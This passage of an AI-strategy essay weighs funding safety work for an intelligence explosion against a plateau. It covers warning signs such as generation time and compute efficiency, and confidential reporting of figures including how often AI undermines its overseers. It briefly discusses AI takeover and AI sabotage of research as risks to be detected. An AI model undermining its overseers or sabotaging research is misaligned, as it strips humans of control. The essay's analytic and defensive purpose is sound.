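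Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) poses a more serious challenge. It compares worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and predicts slower growth after automation in the worlds where it comes later. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Two contributors separately estimated that preventing one is worth 29 and 54 percent more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, mainly because sudden progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world should therefore prioritize the 2027 world only if they could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

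Forethought thinks experts who can start immediately may well pass that test, but doubts that funders do. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend usefully in a year, while a slower path gives time to build organisations and perhaps to hire large numbers of AI researchers. If resources also grow by 10 to 25 percent a year, as the effective altruism community has, they will be two to six times as large after eight years. A slower path also favours work on problems other than takeover, such as protecting democracy, because that work is wasted if AI takes over first.

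However, safety researchers might have less influence over the leading projects by then, especially if governments or Chinese companies ran them. The contributors admit that they could easily have ranked the three worlds differently on another day. Their percentages help show which quantities to multiply, but they are weak evidence about the answer.

### Ten teams and two paths

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. A funder has ten research teams and can assign each to either explosion work, which helps only if AI progress explodes, or plateau work, which helps only if it plateaus.

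- In an explosion, other people supply the equivalent of 5 teams.
- On a plateau, they supply 20, because companies and governments have time to join in.
- Each doubling of the total work on the path that occurs lowers the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points.

If p is the probability of an explosion and x is the number of teams on explosion work, the value of one more team is proportional to p/(5 + x) for explosion work and (1 − p)/(30 − x) for plateau work. The best split makes the two equal:

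x = 35p − 5

If the formula gives less than 0 or more than 10, all the teams should do the same kind of work. The table shows where the best split changes, first under these assumptions and then with one of them changed.

| Assumption | All ten on plateau work if p is below | Five on each at | All ten on explosion work if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 14% | 29% | 43% |
| Preventing a catastrophe is worth 50% more on a plateau | 20% | 38% | 53% |
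| Others supply only 5 teams on either path | 25% | 50% | 75% |

Under the original assumptions, all ten teams should prepare for an explosion once its probability passes 43 percent, even if a plateau is still more likely. If other people did no more safety work on a plateau than in an explosion, that threshold would rise to 75 percent. The case for concentrating on explosions is therefore much weaker if companies and governments would relax during a plateau instead of doing more safety work.

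The split also depends on what counts as an explosion. If it means more than ten years' worth of progress in one year, which the earlier estimate put at 10 to 30 percent likely, between none and about half of the teams should do explosion work. If it means more than three years' worth, estimated at 40 to 65 percent, nine or ten teams should. A funder therefore needs to ask how fast progress would have to be for plateau work to come too late.

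An imperfect split still achieves most of the possible reduction in risk, so getting the teams started matters more than refining the probability. At a probability of 30 percent, the best split lowers the expected risk by 2.6 points, compared with 2.4 if every team does explosion work and 2.0 if every team does plateau work.

### Why a stall is hard to recognise

Early measurements cannot settle which path AI is on. Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that whether growth explodes depends on returns at every later level of capability, so returns over a finite period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. For example, if monthly growth rises from 10 to 20 to 30 percent, it may not keep rising. Even if the pattern continued forever, capability would never become infinite by a fixed date. Ord adds that the outcome is extremely sensitive to small differences near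 the threshold, while measurements of AI ability are rough.

Benchmark scores can also level off while AI keeps improving. If a model gets 90 percent of a test right and halves its errors every year, its next three annual scores are 95, 97.5 and 98.75 percent. Each gain is half the size of the last, so progress seems to be slowing, yet the average number of questions per error doubles every year, from 10 to 80. Once a model answers everything correctly, the test cannot measure further progress.

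Some measures miss whole kinds of improvement. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, can suggest a plateau even when models are improving. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

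This could soon matter for policy. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that perplexity, another way of expressing the same kind of prediction error, could help coordinate an AI slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*). According to Lorica, Anthropic has pointed out that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning and to spend the time finding better training methods. Perplexity could then stay flat while AI became more dangerous.

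Even well-informed reports can seem to contradict each other. On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Five days later, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Stanford AI100 report* that a major Stanford study had found that scaling was hitting limits. Both can be right if making models larger brings smaller gains than it used to, but better training and AI labour more than make up the difference.

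A real stall can end suddenly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. Another new method could have a larger effect after a stall, and restart growth at a faster rate than before, because companies might have kept buying chips to serve customers. If their stock of chips grew 3.3-fold a year, it would be 36 times as large after three years, and companies could move many of those chips to research and training within weeks. If a chip shortage had caused the stall, companies would not have this stockpile, and growth would probably return more gradually.

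*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* calls this kind of stockpile a "compute overhang" and warns that a ban on large training runs could create one too. It presents the danger as a reason to build powerful AI early, while there are fewer spare chips. Building early would give up years of preparation in the hope of a slower takeoff. One commenter also objects that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, not on what companies choose.

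Several years without progress are weaker evidence of a lasting plateau than they seem. Suppose people initially see a 20 percent chance that a stall will last for decades and an 80 percent chance that it is temporary, and that a temporary stall has a 30 percent chance of ending each year. After three years without progress, they should put the chance of a lasting plateau at only 42 percent. After five years, when most governments would have moved on to other problems, that chance is 60 percent, and there is still a 12 percent chance that growth will resume in the sixth year.

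### Four signs and what they would show

No single measure can identify the path, but four together could at least help to distinguish an explosion from a stall and suggest why AI had stalled:

| Sign | Explosion | Stall from a lack of ideas | Stall from a lack of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation time | Keeps falling, at least at first | Little change | Little change, or longer if training runs keep growing |
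| Computing needed for a fixed task | Falls faster and faster | Falls more slowly | Still falls, perhaps more slowly |
| Share of research tasks that AI does | Rises quickly | May still rise | May still rise |
| Progress per unit of compute | Rises | Falls | Holds steady |

Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation time, which is how long each round of improvement takes, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. If successive rounds took 90, 60 and 40 days, progress could keep accelerating. If the next two took 38 and 37 days, the company would probably be close to its minimum generation time. Companies would have to report each kind of round separately, because changing the software tools around a model can take seconds, while pretraining takes months. They should also report how much each round achieved,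 because shorter rounds alone don't show that progress is accelerating.

**Efficiency on fixed tasks.** Tadepalli finds that knowing this input exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for the model's other five inputs together. One existing estimate, which counts only algorithmic changes that help at any scale, implies a gain of about 9 percent a year, while another, based on the prices of open models at a fixed score on a science test, implies a 3.2-fold gain. Companies could narrow this range by reporting how much computing each new model needs to reach the same score on the same private tasks. This measure would remain useful after models had mastered the tasks, because the target score stays fixed.

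Anthropic has sorted its research on models into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each, but Tadepalli notes that the company publishes only the totals. Outsiders can't tell whether the tasks humans still do are routine or will hold up the rest of the research.

Staff surveys are a poor way to measure how much the pace of progress has increased, as Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it observed. Redwood guesses that making researchers work about five times as fast would be enough. The same survey result could therefore mean that a company was far from doubling its pace or almost there. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a negative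 answer, and asked the company for evidence that would give earlier warning.

**Progress per unit of compute** is the gain in capability for each unit of computing power a company uses for research and training. It would help show why progress had slowed. If progress fell by half while spending on chips kept rising, ideas would probably be running out, but if both fell by half, a shortage of chips would be the more likely cause. A company could also raise the ratio for a while by moving from building larger models to kinds of training that use less compute, so this sign should be read with the other three.

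### Who should see the figures?

People can disagree about whether a warning sign has appeared even when a company has defined it in advance. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress runs twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In November 2026 the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, after reading METR's report, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. An outside body should therefore decide whether a company has crossed such a threshold, using a calculation method that everyone agreed on beforehand.

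That body would need data that companies want to keep from rivals, like the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry totals. Good candidates for confidential reporting include how companies divide their computing power, how much of their research budget goes to capital instead of people, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and how often it undermines its overseers. Independent groups could estimate other measures, such as staff numbers, from public sources.

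These figures are most useful in combination. Chan and colleagues give the example of a company that lets AI make more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI's work. Either trend might be harmless alone, but together they would suggest that the company was losing control of its research. This warning would be useful whether AI capabilities plateau or explode.

### Two ways to be wrong

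If people prepare for an explosion that never comes, they waste money and talent, and the public may stop listening to warnings. If they relax during a temporary stall, much stronger AI could later arrive in a world with far more chips, greater dependence on AI, and safeguards designed for weaker systems.

The second mistake can be far more expensive. In an invented example, a programme costs $1 billion a year and keeps emergency plans and trained staff ready throughout a plateau. Growth has a 10 percent chance of restarting suddenly in any year, and if it does, the programme lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. The programme therefore has a 1 in 500 chance of preventing a catastrophe each year. It is worth its cost if a catastrophe would do more than $500 billion of damage, which is less than 1 percent of annual world economic output.

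But some preparations are dangerous in themselves. Governments might give one company emergency powers, exempt it from competition law or let AI take over decisions before anyone had good evidence that doing so was safe. If such a measure had a 1 percent chance each year of leading to a coup or an AI takeover, it would add five times as much risk as the programme above removes. People should therefore be willing to fund cheap, reversible precautions even when an explosion looks unlikely, but demand much stronger evidence before taking steps they can't undo.

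### Work that helps on both paths

Work that helps on both paths can be better than specialised work even if it is less effective on each. When the best split in the example includes specialist teams for both paths, one more specialist team has the same expected value on either path. A team whose work helps on both paths then has a higher expected value if it achieves more than half as much on each path as a specialist team would.

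Several measures probably pass this test. Better security makes it harder for rivals to steal a model during an explosion and slows the spread of dangerous capabilities on a plateau. Reliable records of how companies use their chips would help with either a rapid slowdown or an ordinary audit. Defences against pandemics and better methods for catching AI sabotage are valuable at almost any speed of AI progress. The independent evaluators, waiting periods and ability triggers discussed earlier probably pass too.

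The best time to start work that helps only on a plateau depends on how long the work takes. A long plateau would itself provide time to retrain workers or settle the details of liability law, so most of that work can wait. Forethought points out that delaying some slow work does more harm. Its examples of efforts that help mainly on longer timelines include building a community of AI safety researchers in China, reaching out to students and supporting politicians early in their careers. If nobody starts these efforts now, they may not be ready even in ten years.

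Safety work meant for an intelligence explosion has to be ready before the explosion starts. The most useful work of this kind is detailed planning around existing techniques, which companies can rehearse now. For example, a plan can specify who can stop a training run, which older model a company would fall back on, and how it would run its essential systems without its newest AI.

It is reasonable to first fund the measures that help on both paths, until further spending on them brings clearly smaller gains. Most technical experts who can begin at once should then prepare for an explosion, while funders put more of their remaining money into slow-building work for a plateau. If AI progress stalls, the experts can move to slower problems and apply what they have learned. Assembling and training an emergency team in the first weeks of an explosion would be much harder.
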